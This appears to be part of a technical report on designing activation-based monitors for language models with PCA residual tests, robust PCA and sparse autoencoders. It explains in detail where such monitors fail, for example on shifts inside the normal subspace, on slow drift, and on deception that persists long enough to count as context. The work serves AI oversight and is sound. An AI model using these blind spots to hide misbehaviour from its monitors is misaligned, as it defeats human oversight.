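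PCA may also miss much of this background, because a direction can be active on many tokens without having a large variance. One pair of dense latents closely follows the first principal component, but the others lie mostly outside even the first five. A normal subspace with only a few components would therefore leave part of the dense background in the residual, mixed with any sparse departures.

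The dense subspace also changes with depth. It is similar within layers 0 to 4 and within layers 10 to 22, but the two groups differ, and the last few layers differ from both. Each monitored layer therefore needs its own fit.

### A mean and covariance that move

A fixed covariance also requires the correlations between nearby activations to stay the same throughout a text. Lubana and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each activation and those 5 to 20 tokens earlier. The similarity changed with position in the text, so the correlations are not fixed.

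They also measured how closely an activation resembles its context. They centred the activation xₜ at position t and projected it onto the span of the activations before it. With a context of 500 tokens, the projection accounted for up to 80% of the variance. This is much easier than forecasting, because a projection uses xₜ itself to choose the weights aᵢ that minimise

‖xₜ − Σ aᵢxₜ₋ᵢ‖²

A forecast must use only the earlier activations. The projection also improves automatically as the context grows. In 4,096 dimensions, 500 random directions would account for about 12% of the squared length of an unrelated vector, and 4,096 independent directions would account for all of it. The residual after projection onto a long context is therefore a poor way to detect anomalies. An anomaly that lasts for several tokens would also enter the context and reduce its own later residuals.

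Better evidence on forecasting comes from a baseline that Lubana and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B to reconstruct each activation from earlier ones. It is one half of Temporal Feature Analysis, their method for separating predictable from new information. The baseline explained 29% of the variance on simple stories, 33% on code and 40% on web text, while ordinary SAEs, which receive the full current activation xₜ, explained between 60% and 79%. The baseline's figures may overstate how well activations can be forecast, because the current activation helps choose the weights on past ones. A stronger predictor might do better, but these results suggest that subtracting a forecast from each activation would leave most of its variance.

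Differences between kinds of text can cause larger errors. Suppose half of all normal tokens are prose and half are code, and that PCA discards 1,000 directions, each with a variance of 0.5 for prose and 1.5 for code. The average variance is then 1, and Jackson and Mudholkar's formula, applied to the pooled data, gives a threshold of about 1,107 for a 1% false-alarm rate. But Q is typically about 500 for prose and 1,500 for code, so nearly every code token exceeds the threshold and the actual false-alarm rate is about 50%.

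Choosing the threshold from the pooled data restores the 1% rate but raises the threshold to about 1,640. A prose token would need a shift of about 34 to reach that threshold, compared with 7 to reach the threshold of about 554 fitted to prose alone. A builder therefore has to fit each context separately as well as choose the threshold from data.

One way to find the contexts automatically is to describe normal activations as a collection of local regions. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, did this for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B with a mixture of factor analysers. Each region k has its own mean μₖ and a covariance of the form

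Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

The ten columns of Wₖ describe the main ways in which activations vary inside region k, and the diagonal matrix Ψ describes noise that all regions share. The fits used between 1,000 and 32,000 regions and 100 million activations. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "in", and others covered a broad theme such as films. Gemma's regions became mostly narrow as their number grew, whereas Llama's stayed mostly broad even at 32,000.

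A monitor could score each activation by its distance from the best-fitting region. Shafran and colleagues used the regions to interpret and steer models, so their results don't show how well this score would detect misbehaviour. With more regions, more kinds of activation count as normal. The training text includes plenty of fiction about liars, and a region fitted to those passages could make deceptive activations look normal.

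Retraining the model can also change the normal structure. Luo and colleagues fitted their generative model to the base version of Llama 8B, then applied it to the instruction-tuned version. When reconstructed activations replaced the real ones, the language model's prediction loss rose by 0.051 on the base version and 0.086 on the instruction-tuned version. With an SAE's reconstructions, it rose by 0.198 and 0.222, respectively. Much of the structure evidently survives this kind of training, but a monitor with a tight threshold would still need refitting after an update.

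### Estimating a covariance from too few samples

Fitting by position and context divides the reference data into smaller groups, which makes the covariance harder to estimate. In 4,096 dimensions, a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries. An estimate from n activations has rank at most n − 1, so with 4,096 or fewer activations, some directions appear to have no variance, and the ordinary Mahalanobis distance would require division by zero.

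Having more samples than dimensions solves that problem but can still leave large errors in the estimated variances. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are four independent samples per dimension. The estimated eigenvalues then range from about 0.25 to 2.25, according to the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices. Because the Mahalanobis distance divides by these estimates, it exaggerates squared deviations up to fourfold along some directions. With 250 samples per dimension, or about a million activations, the range narrows to between 0.88 and 1.13.

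These figures assume independent samples, and neighbouring tokens are far from independent. A million tokens from 2,000 texts contain much less information about the covariance than one token from each of a million texts. Luo and colleagues took one token per document and compared samples of 50,000 activations using the Fréchet distance, which depends only on each sample's mean and covariance. For Llama 8B, two samples of real activations were 2.60 apart through sampling error alone, while the output of their generative model was 5.93 from the real data. Even with 50,000 documents, the sampling error was nearly half as large as the model's distance from the real data.

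Shrinkage reduces the error by pulling the estimated eigenvalues towards their average. If S is the sample covariance and d the number of dimensions, a simple version is

Σ̂ = (1 − ρ)S + ρ(tr S / d)I

where tr S is the sum of the eigenvalues and ρ lies between 0 and 1. With an average eigenvalue of 1 and ρ = 0.2, estimates of 0.25 and 2.25 become 0.4 and 2.0. The disadvantage is that shrinkage also raises variances that really are small, so the monitor becomes less sensitive to shifts in those directions. *TrajGuard* (2026), a monitor for jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training), projects activations onto a PCA subspace first and then applies shrinkage, which leaves far fewer variances to estimate.

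Another option is to discard the directions in which normal data barely vary. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* (2025) describes a detector that drops every direction with an eigenvalue below about 10⁻⁷. This makes the covariance invertible, but the detector can no longer detect shifts in those directions, which may be the clearest anomalies. A separate Q-statistic for the discarded directions would keep these shifts detectable.

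Shafran and colleagues avoid the problem by estimating fewer numbers for each local region. Their 32,000 regions have about 3,000 activations each on average, too few to estimate a full covariance in Llama's 4,096 dimensions. They instead estimate ten directions per region, which takes only about 41,000 numbers per region, and use all the regions together to estimate the shared noise.

### Residuals that are not Gaussian

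Reports disagree on whether activations are Gaussian, partly because they measure different things. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the vectors that enter each layer's feed-forward network as single-peaked and roughly Gaussian, apart from a few heavy-tailed outliers. *RDQ* (2026), a paper on model compression, reports that a standard test rejects a Gaussian distribution at more than four fifths of Llama 3 8B's 32 layers, and that one layer's distribution has two peaks. *Sliding Networks* (2026) reports a nearly Gaussian residual stream in a small model, though the model's first layer also contains strongly skewed internal values. But those measurements describe how the coordinates of a single vector are distributed, whereas a PCA test depends on how activations vary across tokens.

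A threshold depends only on the largest 1% or so of Q-statistics on normal data. An activation distribution can look Gaussian overall and still produce too many large Q-statistics. Jensen and Solomon found that Q tolerates non-Gaussian data, but this offers limited reassurance, because the threshold fails badly in the prose and code example even though the activations for each kind of text are perfectly Gaussian.

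The Mahalanobis distance has a similar weakness. *Streaming robust covariance estimation and sequential outlier detection* (2026) points out that the squared distance follows a chi-square distribution when the mean and covariance are known, but may not when a robust estimate replaces the true covariance. One correction multiplies all the squared distances by a constant so that their median matches the chi-square median. This corrects the middle of the distribution but may leave the tail wrong, and the tail determines the false-alarm rate.

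A safer method is to score normal data that was not used for fitting and set the threshold at the desired percentile. This takes a lot of data. With 1,000 independent cases and a 1% target, only about ten scores lie above the threshold, and the real false-alarm rate could easily be between 0.4% and 1.6%. With 100,000 cases, it would probably be within 0.07 percentage points of the target. Tokens from one conversation are not independent, so the builder should count conversations when judging sample size. Each position range or kind of text with its own threshold needs a separate sample this large.

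## How can the dense part be separated from the sparse part?

A builder must assume something about both the dense part and the sparse part to separate them, because several decompositions can fit the same activation equally well. Suppose activations have two coordinates, the normal subspace consists of the multiples of p = (1, 0), and the dictionary has two entries, a = (0.6, 0.8) and b = (0, 1). The activation (3, 4) could be 5a, with no background, or 3p + 4b, which is some background plus a different concept. Both decompositions use one dictionary entry and leave no remainder.

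### Robust PCA

The camera example comes from work on robust PCA, which assumes that the background has few dimensions and that everything else touches few entries of the data. Stack the observations as the columns of a matrix M with n₁ rows and n₂ columns. The aim is to write M = L + S, where L has low rank, meaning that its columns all lie in a space of few dimensions, and most entries of S are zero. Minimising the rank of L and the number of non-zero entries in S directly is computationally intractable, so Candès and colleagues solve a substitute problem:

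minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖S‖₁ subject to L + S = M

The first term, the nuclear norm, is the sum of L's singular values, whereas the rank is the number of them that are non-zero. Each extra direction in the background therefore adds to the penalty. The second term is the sum of the absolute values of S's entries, and λ sets the penalty on a sparse entry relative to a background direction. The problem is convex, so any solution that is locally the best is also the best overall.

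Some matrices still can't be split uniquely into L and S. *Compressive Principal Component Pursuit* (Wright, Ganesh and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a matrix with a single 1 and zeros everywhere else. It has rank one and is sparse, so it could belong entirely to L or entirely to S. Candès and colleagues exclude such cases with two conditions.

The first condition, incoherence, requires the background to be spread over many coordinates and many observations. Let L = UΣVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of L, let r be its rank, and let eᵢ be the vector with a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. Incoherence with parameter ν means that

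‖Uᵀeᵢ‖² ≤ νr/n₁ for every row i,

‖Vᵀeⱼ‖² ≤ νr/n₂ for every column j,

and no entry of UVᵀ exceeds √(νr/(n₁n₂)) in absolute value.

The quantity ‖Uᵀeᵢ‖² is the share of coordinate axis i that lies inside the background space. These shares average r/n₁, so ν is close to 1 when the background is spread evenly across the coordinates and large when it is concentrated on a few.

The second condition is that the non-zero entries of S are in random positions. Otherwise they could all be in one column and exactly cancel that column of L, and no method could recover it.

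For a square matrix with n rows, Candès and colleagues proved that setting λ = 1/√n recovers both L and S exactly, with probability at least 1 − c/n¹⁰, as long as

rank(L) ≤ ρ₁n / (ν(log n)²) and S has at most ρ₂n² non-zero entries,

where c, ρ₁ and ρ₂ are fixed constants. The corrupted entries can be arbitrarily large, and they can make up a fixed fraction of the whole matrix. For a rectangular matrix, the n in λ becomes the larger of the two dimensions.

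Real data also contain small errors everywhere. *Stable Principal Component Pursuit* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2010) therefore adds a noise term, M = L + S + Z, and assumes that ‖Z‖_F, the square root of the sum of Z's squared entries, is at most δ. It minimises the same two terms but requires only that ‖M − L − S‖_F ≤ δ. Under the same conditions, the squared errors in L and S add up to at most Cn²δ² for a constant C. The error therefore goes to zero as the noise does, but the guarantee is very loose: the paper's explicit bound on the total error is about 18nδ, which is about 73,000 times δ when n is 4,096.

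The λ that recovers L and S in theory may also be the wrong one for raising alarms. In *Robust PCA for Anomaly Detection in Cyber Networks*, Paffenroth, Kay and Servi (2016) point out that it isn't clear what a "true" L and S would mean for measured network traffic. They instead chose λ by how well the resulting detector caught two labelled kinds of attack. On a third kind, not used for tuning, the detector had a false-alarm rate close to zero and still caught a reasonable share of the attack packets. The same argument applies to activations, which have no known true L and S either.

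### Sparse in coordinates or sparse in directions

Robust PCA does not transfer directly to language models because it isolates departures that affect few coordinates, and even one active concept probably changes nearly every entry in its column.

As a rough calculation, suppose M holds a million activations, each with 4,096 dimensions, which makes λ = 0.001. A concept adds 1 or −1 to every coordinate, in a fixed pattern, on k of the tokens. In S, its penalty is 0.001 × 4,096 × k, or about 4.1k. In L, it is one direction with a singular value of √(4,096k), so its penalty is 64√k. The penalty in L is lower once k passes 244. Considered on its own, any such concept that occurs on more than about one token in 4,100 would wrongly count as background.

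Robust PCA would instead put the extreme coordinates that many models have on first tokens in S. If the million activations come from 2,000 texts and one coordinate equals 2,500 on each first token, those values add 5,000 to the objective as part of S and about 112,000 as part of L. Robust PCA would thus treat a normal and necessary part of the model as a sparse departure and many real concepts as background, which is nearly the reverse of what a monitor needs.

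The natural repair is to look for sparsity in a dictionary of directions. Mardani and Mateos (2012), in *Recovery of Low-Rank Plus Compressed Sparse Matrices*, did this for the traffic problem that Lakhina and colleagues had studied, and Rambhatla, Li and Haupt (2019), in *A Dictionary Based Generalization of Robust PCA*, proved recovery under weaker conditions. With D as the known dictionary, the problem becomes

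minimise ‖L‖_* + λ‖A‖₁ subject to M = L + DA,

where each column of A holds the strengths s for one activation. Recovery now depends on the background not resembling the dictionary. One measure of resemblance is the largest share of any dictionary entry's squared length that falls inside the background space. In the two-coordinate example, that share is 0.36 for entry a and 0 for entry b. When the dictionary has more entries than the data have dimensions, any small group of entries must also be close to perpendicular.

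The theorem covers only extremely sparse departures. It allows at most n₂/(2r) non-zero strengths in all of A, so a background of ten dimensions permits at most one active entry for every 20 activations, whereas an SAE on a language model often has around 100 active latents per activation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the separation may well work far beyond it, but the theorem no longer guarantees the result there. *A Dictionary-Based Generalization of Robust PCA with Applications to Target Localization* (2019) extends the theory to departures that affect whole columns, which is closer to a monitor's task of picking out suspicious tokens.

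### Dense-and-sparse coding

All these versions of robust PCA split a fixed collection of data. A monitor has to split each new activation as it arrives, using directions that the builder has already fixed. Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, study this problem in the form

y = Ax + Bu

Here y is one observation, x is a dense list of coefficients and u is a sparse one. For a monitor, y would be the centred activation, A would hold the normal directions P, and B would be the dictionary D. This model is the closest match in the statistical literature to x = μ + Pz + Ds + e, though it omits the remainder e.

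Suppose first that someone knows which s entries of u are non-zero and that the corresponding columns of B are linearly independent. Two different decompositions could then exist only if some non-zero vector lay both in the space of the dense directions and in the space of the active columns. Tasissa and colleagues rule this out by requiring a positive angle between the two spaces. If U and V are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning each space, the condition is

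σ₁(UᵀV) < 1,

where σ₁, the largest singular value, is the cosine of the smallest angle between the spaces.

In monitoring, the active entries aren't known in advance, so separation requires stronger conditions. Any 2s columns of B must be linearly independent, and the angle must stay positive when the active columns are combined with any other s columns. The two-coordinate example fails the angle condition because entries a and b together span the whole plane, which includes p.

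Thousands of dimensions leave much more room. With 100 normal directions and 100 active entries, the two spaces have 100 and 200 dimensions, and if they were placed at random in 4,096 dimensions, they would meet only at zero. But training does not place dictionary entries at random. Ordinary SAEs also learn latents for the background, including the pair that closely follows the first principal component, and these latents lie almost entirely inside the normal subspace. If the cosine between a latent and that subspace is 0.99, only 14% of the latent's length points outside it, so a little noise can determine whether the monitor reports a rare concept or a slightly unusual background.

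Uniqueness doesn't supply a way to find the answer. For that, Tasissa and colleagues propose another convex problem:

minimise ‖Ax‖² + ‖u‖₁ subject to y = Ax + Bu

They prove that it finds the right x and u with high probability if three main conditions hold. The number of coordinates must be at least proportional to s log n, where n is now the number of dictionary entries. The overlap between the active entries and the dense directions must satisfy ‖B_SᵀA‖ ≤ 1/(32‖x‖₂), where B_S holds the active columns. A similar limit, 1/(32‖x‖_∞), applies to the inactive entries, where ‖x‖_∞ is the largest dense coefficient in absolute value. They also assume that the rows of A and B are random draws.

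The two overlap limits tighten as the dense coefficients grow, because a strong background can look like a dictionary entry even when it overlaps with that entry only slightly. This makes separation difficult in language models, where the background can be far stronger than any one concept. In simulations with 100 sparse columns, Tasissa and colleagues also found that recovery became harder when they raised the number of dense columns from a tenth to half of the number of coordinates.

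These guarantees assume that A and B are known. For real data, Tasissa and colleagues built an autoencoder that learns both, together with the coefficients for each observation, by minimising

½‖y − Ax − Bu‖² + ‖Ax‖²/(2λₓ) + λᵤ‖u‖₁

summed over the data. The settings λₓ and λᵤ control how freely it uses each part. They tested it on images. In one network trained on handwritten digits, 25 of the 400 columns were dense. These made up 28% of the 50 most important columns for reconstruction, but none of the most important ones for a digit classifier trained afterwards. The sparse part therefore held most of what distinguished one digit from another, which is encouraging for monitoring. The division was not fixed, however. When they trained the classifier and the autoencoder together, dense columns made up between 8% and 84% of the most important ones for classification, depending on the settings.

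### Predicting the background from context

Temporal Feature Analysis, the method that Lubana and colleagues designed for language models, makes a different assumption. It treats whatever the context already contains as background and whatever the current token adds as sparse. This suits activations whose correlations change along the text, because the background no longer has to stay in one fixed subspace. For the activation xₜ at position t, the method works as follows:

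1. An encoder rewrites xₜ and all earlier activations as codes, which are lists of strengths for the entries of one shared dictionary D.
2. An attention layer, the same kind of component that transformers use to gather information from earlier tokens, compares the current code with the earlier ones. It gives each earlier code a weight, and the weighted average is the predictable code z_p. The predictable part of the activation is Dz_p.
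3. The method subtracts Dz_p from xₜ, multiplies what is left by Dᵀ and keeps only the largest strengths. These form the new code z_n, and the new part of the activation is Dz_n.
4. The sum D(z_p + z_n) is the reconstruction.

Training minimises the average of

‖xₜ − D(z_p + z_n)‖² + λR(z_n),

where R is a sparsity penalty. The penalty applies only to the new code. The predictable code can use as many dictionary entries as it likes, but it has to build them from the context, while the new code can use any entry but only a few at a time.

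Lubana and colleagues trained Temporal Feature Analysis and several ordinary SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. The table compares Temporal Feature Analysis with the best of those SAEs, a BatchTopK SAE, which limits the average number of active latents per token. The last three columns describe the two parts of Temporal Feature Analysis separately.

| Text | Variance explained, SAE | Variance explained, both parts | Predictable part's share of length | Variance explained, predictable part alone | Variance explained, new part alone |
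|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories | 72% | 73% | 76% | 11% | 64% |
| Web text | 79% | 79% | 81% | 17% | 66% |
| Code | 75% | 75% | 74% | 14% | 65% |

The split doesn't make reconstruction worse, but it doesn't improve it much either. How much of the signal each part holds depends on the measure. The predictable part accounts for about three quarters or more of the reconstruction's length, but the new part explains most of the variance. Both can be true. For example, a quantity that fluctuates by about 1 around 10 gets nearly all its size from the constant 10 but all its variance from the fluctuations. The predictable part seems to be similarly large and slow to change. Removing it would therefore take away much of each activation's length but leave a monitor with most of the variation to search through.

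The two parts behave differently over time. Lubana and colleagues split the activations for a text into a slow-changing and a fast-changing half and measured each half's similarity to the codes on a scale from 0 to 1. The predictable code scored 0.75 with the slow half and 0.18 with the fast half, while the new code scored 0.19 and 0.75. Ordinary SAEs scored at most 0.37 with the slow half and 0.54 with the fast half, so they mix the two. On chat transcripts, only the predictable code cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

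This is useful for interpretation but creates a problem for monitoring. If a model deceives for several paragraphs, the relevant concept is new only at the start. After that, it is in the context, and the method can assign it to the predictable part. A monitor that read only the new code might get a short signal at the onset and nothing afterwards, so it would have to track the predictable code too. Features from earlier context can also stay active after the subject changes. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which describes a related method whose sparse features change more smoothly from token to token, tested it on four unrelated texts joined end to end. Most of the strongest features switched on or off at the boundaries between texts, but some stayed active in text unrelated to them.

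The training objective also doesn't fully determine the split. The sparse code dominates early in training, and the predictable code normally takes over later. In some runs the sparse code then suddenly became dominant again, leaving nothing for the predictable code to reconstruct. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama, until Lubana and colleagues switched from a per-token limit on active latents to BatchTopK. In a layer about 80% of the way through Llama 3.1 8B, the predictable code never became dominant. Lubana and colleagues suggest training the predictable code to reconstruct the activation by itself and the sparse code to reconstruct only what is left, which would remove the competition between them.

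Lubana and colleagues built Temporal Feature Analysis to interpret models and evaluated it on stories, ambiguous sentences and dialogue. There are no known tests of it as a monitor, so it is unclear how useful it would be for catching deception or misuse.

### Removing the background first

The simplest approach is to remove the top principal components from the activations and train an SAE on what remains. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, tested a minimal version on ten language models, removing only the first component. In the middle layers they studied, that component accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance, mainly because of the extreme coordinates. Leaving out the first token reduced its share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B.

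They found that an ordinary SAE represents this component differently each time it is trained. They trained several SAEs from different random starting points and ranked each SAE's latents by how much removing them worsened the language model's predictions. In the five worst-affected models, about 44 to 48 of the top 50 latents had no close match in another SAE, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 randomly chosen latents.

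The cause is the ambiguity from the start of this section. Delisle and Tan's main SAEs limit how many latents are active but not how strong they are. Such an SAE can represent 6p with one latent along p at strength 6, or with two latents along (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each at strength 5, because the parts perpendicular to p cancel. Both versions are exact and within the limit. Adding a penalty on total strength favours the first, whose total is 6 instead of 10. On GPT-2, such a penalty raised the share of the top 50 latents with a match from 6% to 95%, with almost no change in reconstruction.

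Removing the component before training worked about as well. In the models with the problem, the share of top latents with a match rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error in reconstructing everything outside the component also fell, by 34% in Qwen 2.5 7B and by 1–5% in the other models. In three models that Delisle and Tan checked, an ordinary SAE used about 63 of its 64 active latents for the component on tokens with extreme values. Removing the component freed those latents to represent other things.

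Reproducible latents matter for a monitor because an alarm attributed to one latent is hard to trust if a second training run would have produced a different latent. But reproducibility improved only for the most important latents. Across whole dictionaries, the share with a match stayed between 44% and 68%. Delisle and Tan also trained small probes on 20 latents to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topics, and removing the component changed average accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model. They did not test anomaly detection.

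Subtracting the background also removes some information from the residual. In the two-coordinate example, the projection removes 3p from the activation (3, 4) and leaves (0, 4). It also turns both dictionary entries into multiples of (0, 1), so no SAE trained on the residuals could distinguish a from b. Only the discarded coordinate, z = 3, still distinguishes them. A monitor that uses this method should therefore keep z and examine it together with the sparse code.

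### Choosing a recipe

The methods above suggest three ways to build the two parts of a monitor.

| Recipe | Main assumption | Cost | What stays unidentified |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, then an SAE on the residual | The background lies in a fixed subspace of high variance | Lowest: one PCA fit, one SAE, and a projection for each token | Concepts that differ only inside the normal subspace, and much of the dictionary |
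| Joint fitting of dense and sparse parts | The dictionary overlaps little with the background | An optimisation, or a network that imitates one, for each token | How to divide any overlap, which the penalty settings decide |
| Context prediction, then a sparse code | The background is whatever earlier tokens make predictable | Highest for long texts: attention over the codes of all earlier tokens | Whether a lasting state is normal context or continuing misbehaviour |

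Joint fitting has the best theory, but its guarantees assume known dictionaries with little overlap, and it has mainly been tested on images. Context prediction fits the behaviour of language models most naturally, but a monitor built on it would have to handle unstable training and misbehaviour that becomes part of the context. PCA followed by an SAE is the best starting point on present evidence. It takes little compute, PCA gives the same background on every run with the same data, and Delisle and Tan have measured its benefits on language models, at least for one component.

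It is still unsettled how many directions to remove. Removing a few principal components would deal with the extreme coordinates but leave most of the dense latents. A builder could instead remove the subspace that an SAE's dense latents span, as Sun, Stolfo and colleagues did in their retraining experiment. Nobody appears to have compared these options for monitoring. Until someone does, it is sensible to follow Paffenroth and colleagues and choose the number by how well the finished monitor detects some labelled misbehaviour, while holding out at least one other kind of misbehaviour for the final test.

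## What does a monitor of dense structure miss?

A monitor based on PCA misses changes that stay within the ordinary range of the normal subspace, and it can't distinguish harmful departures from harmless ones. Removing more directions as background makes the Q-statistic miss more, because it measures only what lies outside the subspace.

### Changes that leave no residual

Suppose some misbehaviour adds a change of size f along a unit direction θ, so that the activation becomes x + fθ. PCA removes the part of θ inside the normal subspace and leaves

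θ̃ = (I − PPᵀ)θ,

which has a length between 0 and 1. If r is the residual that the activation would have had anyway, then

Q = ‖r + fθ̃‖² = ‖r‖² + 2f(r·θ̃) + f²‖θ̃‖².

When θ lies entirely inside the normal subspace, θ̃ is zero and Q stays the same however large f is.

When θ lies partly outside, a large enough change always triggers the alarm. If the activation would otherwise have passed the test, detection is guaranteed once the change's own residual, which has length f‖θ̃‖, is longer than 2δ, where δ is again the square root of the threshold. The condition is therefore

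f > 2δ/‖θ̃‖.

Lakhina and colleagues state this condition for their network test. In the five-dimensional example, the condition guarantees detection of a change larger than about 6.7 units if the direction of the change is wholly outside the normal subspace. If only a tenth of the direction's length is outside, the change must exceed about 67 units for detection to be guaranteed.

These figures assume the worst case, in which ordinary variation points directly against the change. With typical variation, the Q test has an 82% chance of catching a change of 40 units that has a tenth of its length outside the dense structure. Such a change adds 4 units to the residual, so the test is as likely to catch it as a shift of 4 along the third axis.

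An anomaly is unlikely to align perfectly with the normal subspace, but it can align with it more than a random direction would. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 2.4% of its squared length inside a subspace of 100 dimensions. The normal subspace tends to line up with whatever varies most, so an anomaly in a highly variable part of the system is harder to detect than one of the same size elsewhere. When Lakhina and colleagues added equal spikes to every flow in their network, the test tended to miss more of them on the larger flows. Another reason they give is that a large flow is more likely to have a dip of its own that cancels the spike.

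There is a little evidence on how far harmful directions overlap with dense structure in language models. *Before the Last Token* (2026) examines jailbreaks that a probe on the prompt's final token missed. It measures how much of the direction associated with them lies in a PCA subspace fitted to activations across the whole prompt. The subspace contained 11.5% of the direction's squared length for a Llama model, 29.2% for Mistral and 33.7% for OLMo3. If a monitor used that subspace as its normal subspace, the change needed to guarantee detection would be only 6% to 23% larger than with no overlap. But the paper uses the subspace to diagnose the probe's failures, and a subspace fitted to represent normal activations could overlap more or less.

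### Unusual and ordinary positions inside the subspace

The T² statistic detects some of the points that Q misses. Point B, the earlier point 40 units out along the first axis, has a Q of 0 but a T² of 16, above the 1% limit of 9.2. Point C, 15 units out along the same axis, also has a Q of 0, and its T² is 225/100 = 2.25, so it passes both tests. It also passes the Mahalanobis test, which has a limit of 15.1.

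Lowering the T² limit would not help, because a limit low enough to flag C would also flag 32% of normal points. About 13% of normal points lie at least as far out along the first axis as C. With the limit at 9.2, a point must be about 30 units from the mean along the first axis for T² to flag it, whereas a shift of 3.4 along the third axis is enough to trigger the Q test if nothing else in the activation varies.

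C could still be a sign of trouble. Suppose the first axis tracked how uncertain the model is about the next token, as some dense latents do. A value of 15 might be typical at the start of a story but very odd halfway through a well-known quotation. T² compares the value with all normal text at once, so it wouldn't show that the value is odd for its context.

T² also misses gaps in the normal data. If the first coordinate is always close to −10 for prose and close to +10 for code, its mean is 0 and its variance is about 100. A token at 0 then has a T² of 0, the most normal score possible, although no normal token is near that position. Describing normal activations as a collection of local regions would solve this problem.

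Even so, a monitor should include T². Camacho, Pérez-Villegas and colleagues, in *PCA-based Multivariate Statistical Network Monitoring for Anomaly Detection*, criticise Lakhina and colleagues for testing only the residual. They converted two days of security logs from a simulated company network of about 5,000 machines into 112 counts for each minute. Some anomalies stood out only in T², including a minute in which the firewall blocked more than 700 attempts to connect to an outside file server. They add that testing only the residual becomes a bigger problem as the number of components grows, because more of the variation then falls inside the subspace.

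### Narrowing the normal range with context

A natural way to try to catch point C is to compare it with what is normal at that place in the text. Suppose a model of the context predicts part of the movement along the first axis, and C is 15 units away from the prediction. If context explained 80% of the variance, the remaining variance would be 20 and C's T² would be 225/20 = 11.3, so the monitor would catch it. If context explained only 40%, the remaining variance would be 60 and T² would be 3.8, so C would still pass. Context would have to explain more than about 76% of the variance for the monitor to catch C.

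The lower figure is closer to the average that Lubana and colleagues' forecasting baseline achieved across all directions. But some high-variance directions change slowly, so they may be much more predictable from context than the average direction.

In one study of network monitoring, accounting for patterns over time sharply reduced false alarms. Brauckhoff, Salamatian and May (2009), in *Applying PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, recorded 28 measures of the traffic on one link of an internet provider for three weeks. An ordinary PCA test, fitted on the first two days, caught 90% of the anomalies in one class of traffic, but with a false-alarm rate of 49%. They then subtracted the usual weekly pattern and a running mean, and attached earlier samples to each observation so that PCA could also learn correlations over time. The new version caught 93% of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate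 below 7%.

Part of the improvement came from centring the data, which the first version had not done. Adding more history soon stopped helping. In the version without the weekly correction, performance fell once each observation covered four or more time steps, and most of the missed anomalies came late in the three weeks. Brauckhoff and colleagues think the traffic had changed since the model was fitted, and that a model with more parameters is more sensitive to such changes. An activation monitor that uses a lot of context could have the same weakness.

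A monitor that uses context can also miss a gradual drift, because the drift becomes part of the context. The running mean that Brauckhoff and colleagues subtracted covered the previous 20 samples. Suppose a monitor predicts the first coordinate from the mean of the previous 20 tokens, leaving a residual variance of 20. If the coordinate then drifts by 1 unit per token, the prediction lags 10.5 units behind. T² is then only 5.5, so the drift alone never triggers an alarm, even after 100 tokens, when the activation is ten of its original standard deviations from the mean. A test against the fixed mean would trigger an alarm after about 30 tokens. Running both tests is therefore better than running either alone, although a slow drift that stopped at 15 units would trigger neither.

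### How many directions to keep

What the monitor misses depends on k, the number of components in the normal subspace, and there is no reliable way to choose k. Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007), in *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, repeated the network tests on a week of data from two research networks, Abilene in the United States and Géant in Europe. They grouped the traffic by entry router, by incoming link or, on Abilene, by origin and destination. They inspected a large share of the alarms by hand, so their false-positive rate is the share of alarms that were false, not the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm.

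When Géant's traffic was grouped by entry router, this rate varied between 3.1% and 15.8% as k ranged from 2 to 6. When the traffic was grouped by incoming link, the rate rose from 9.2% at k = 6 to 31.6% at k = 8. On Abilene's incoming links, the rate was at least 40% for every k tested.

They also checked the rule that Lakhina and colleagues had used, which stops at the first component with a jump of more than three standard deviations. The table compares the k from this rule with the k that Ringberg and colleagues thought best balanced false alarms and total detections.

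| Network and grouping | Best k | k chosen by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Géant, entry router | 3 | 2 |
| Abilene, entry router | 2 | 0 |
| Abilene, origin and destination | 5 | 1 |

On Géant, using one component fewer than the best k about tripled the false-positive rate. The best rule tested for choosing k was to look for the bend in a plot of variance per component. It usually came within one or two of the best k, which is still too imprecise when such small errors matter so much. On Abilene's incoming links, the bend came between 2 and 6 components, while keeping 90% of the variance would have required at least 95.

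Ringberg and colleagues examined only events that PCA had flagged, so they could not measure how many anomalies the test missed. Their results show how k affects false alarms, but not how quickly the subspace captures real anomalies as k grows.

Camacho and colleagues reply that much of this sensitivity comes from poor practice. They recommend testing both Q and T², and setting the limits on observations left out of the fit. The five-dimensional example supports testing both. Raising k from 2 to 3 moves point A's axis into the normal subspace, so its Q falls from 16 to 0. But its T² rises from 0 to 16, above the new limit of 11.3, so the monitor still flags it.

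They also consider it safer to keep too few components than too many. If PCA keeps too many, it overfits the reference data and Q raises false alarms, while keeping too few may let some faults that T² would have caught escape both tests. That advice suits a factory, where false alarms are the main nuisance, better than it suits a monitor for rare and serious misbehaviour. Camacho and colleagues concede that how best to choose k is still an open research question.

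Huang, Sethu and Kandasamy (2016), in *A New Approach to Dimensionality Reduction for Anomaly Detection in Data Traffic*, object to choosing k from normal data at all. They argue that the relevant structure is the difference between normal and current traffic, which changes over time. Their method computes one covariance matrix for the reference data and another for a recent window, and compares the subspaces spanned by the leading components of each. If the columns of A and B span the two subspaces, the angle θ between them satisfies

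sin θ = ‖(I − AAᵀ)B‖,

where the norm is the largest singular value. The method looks for the number of components that makes the angle largest, and uses that angle as a measure of how much the traffic has changed.

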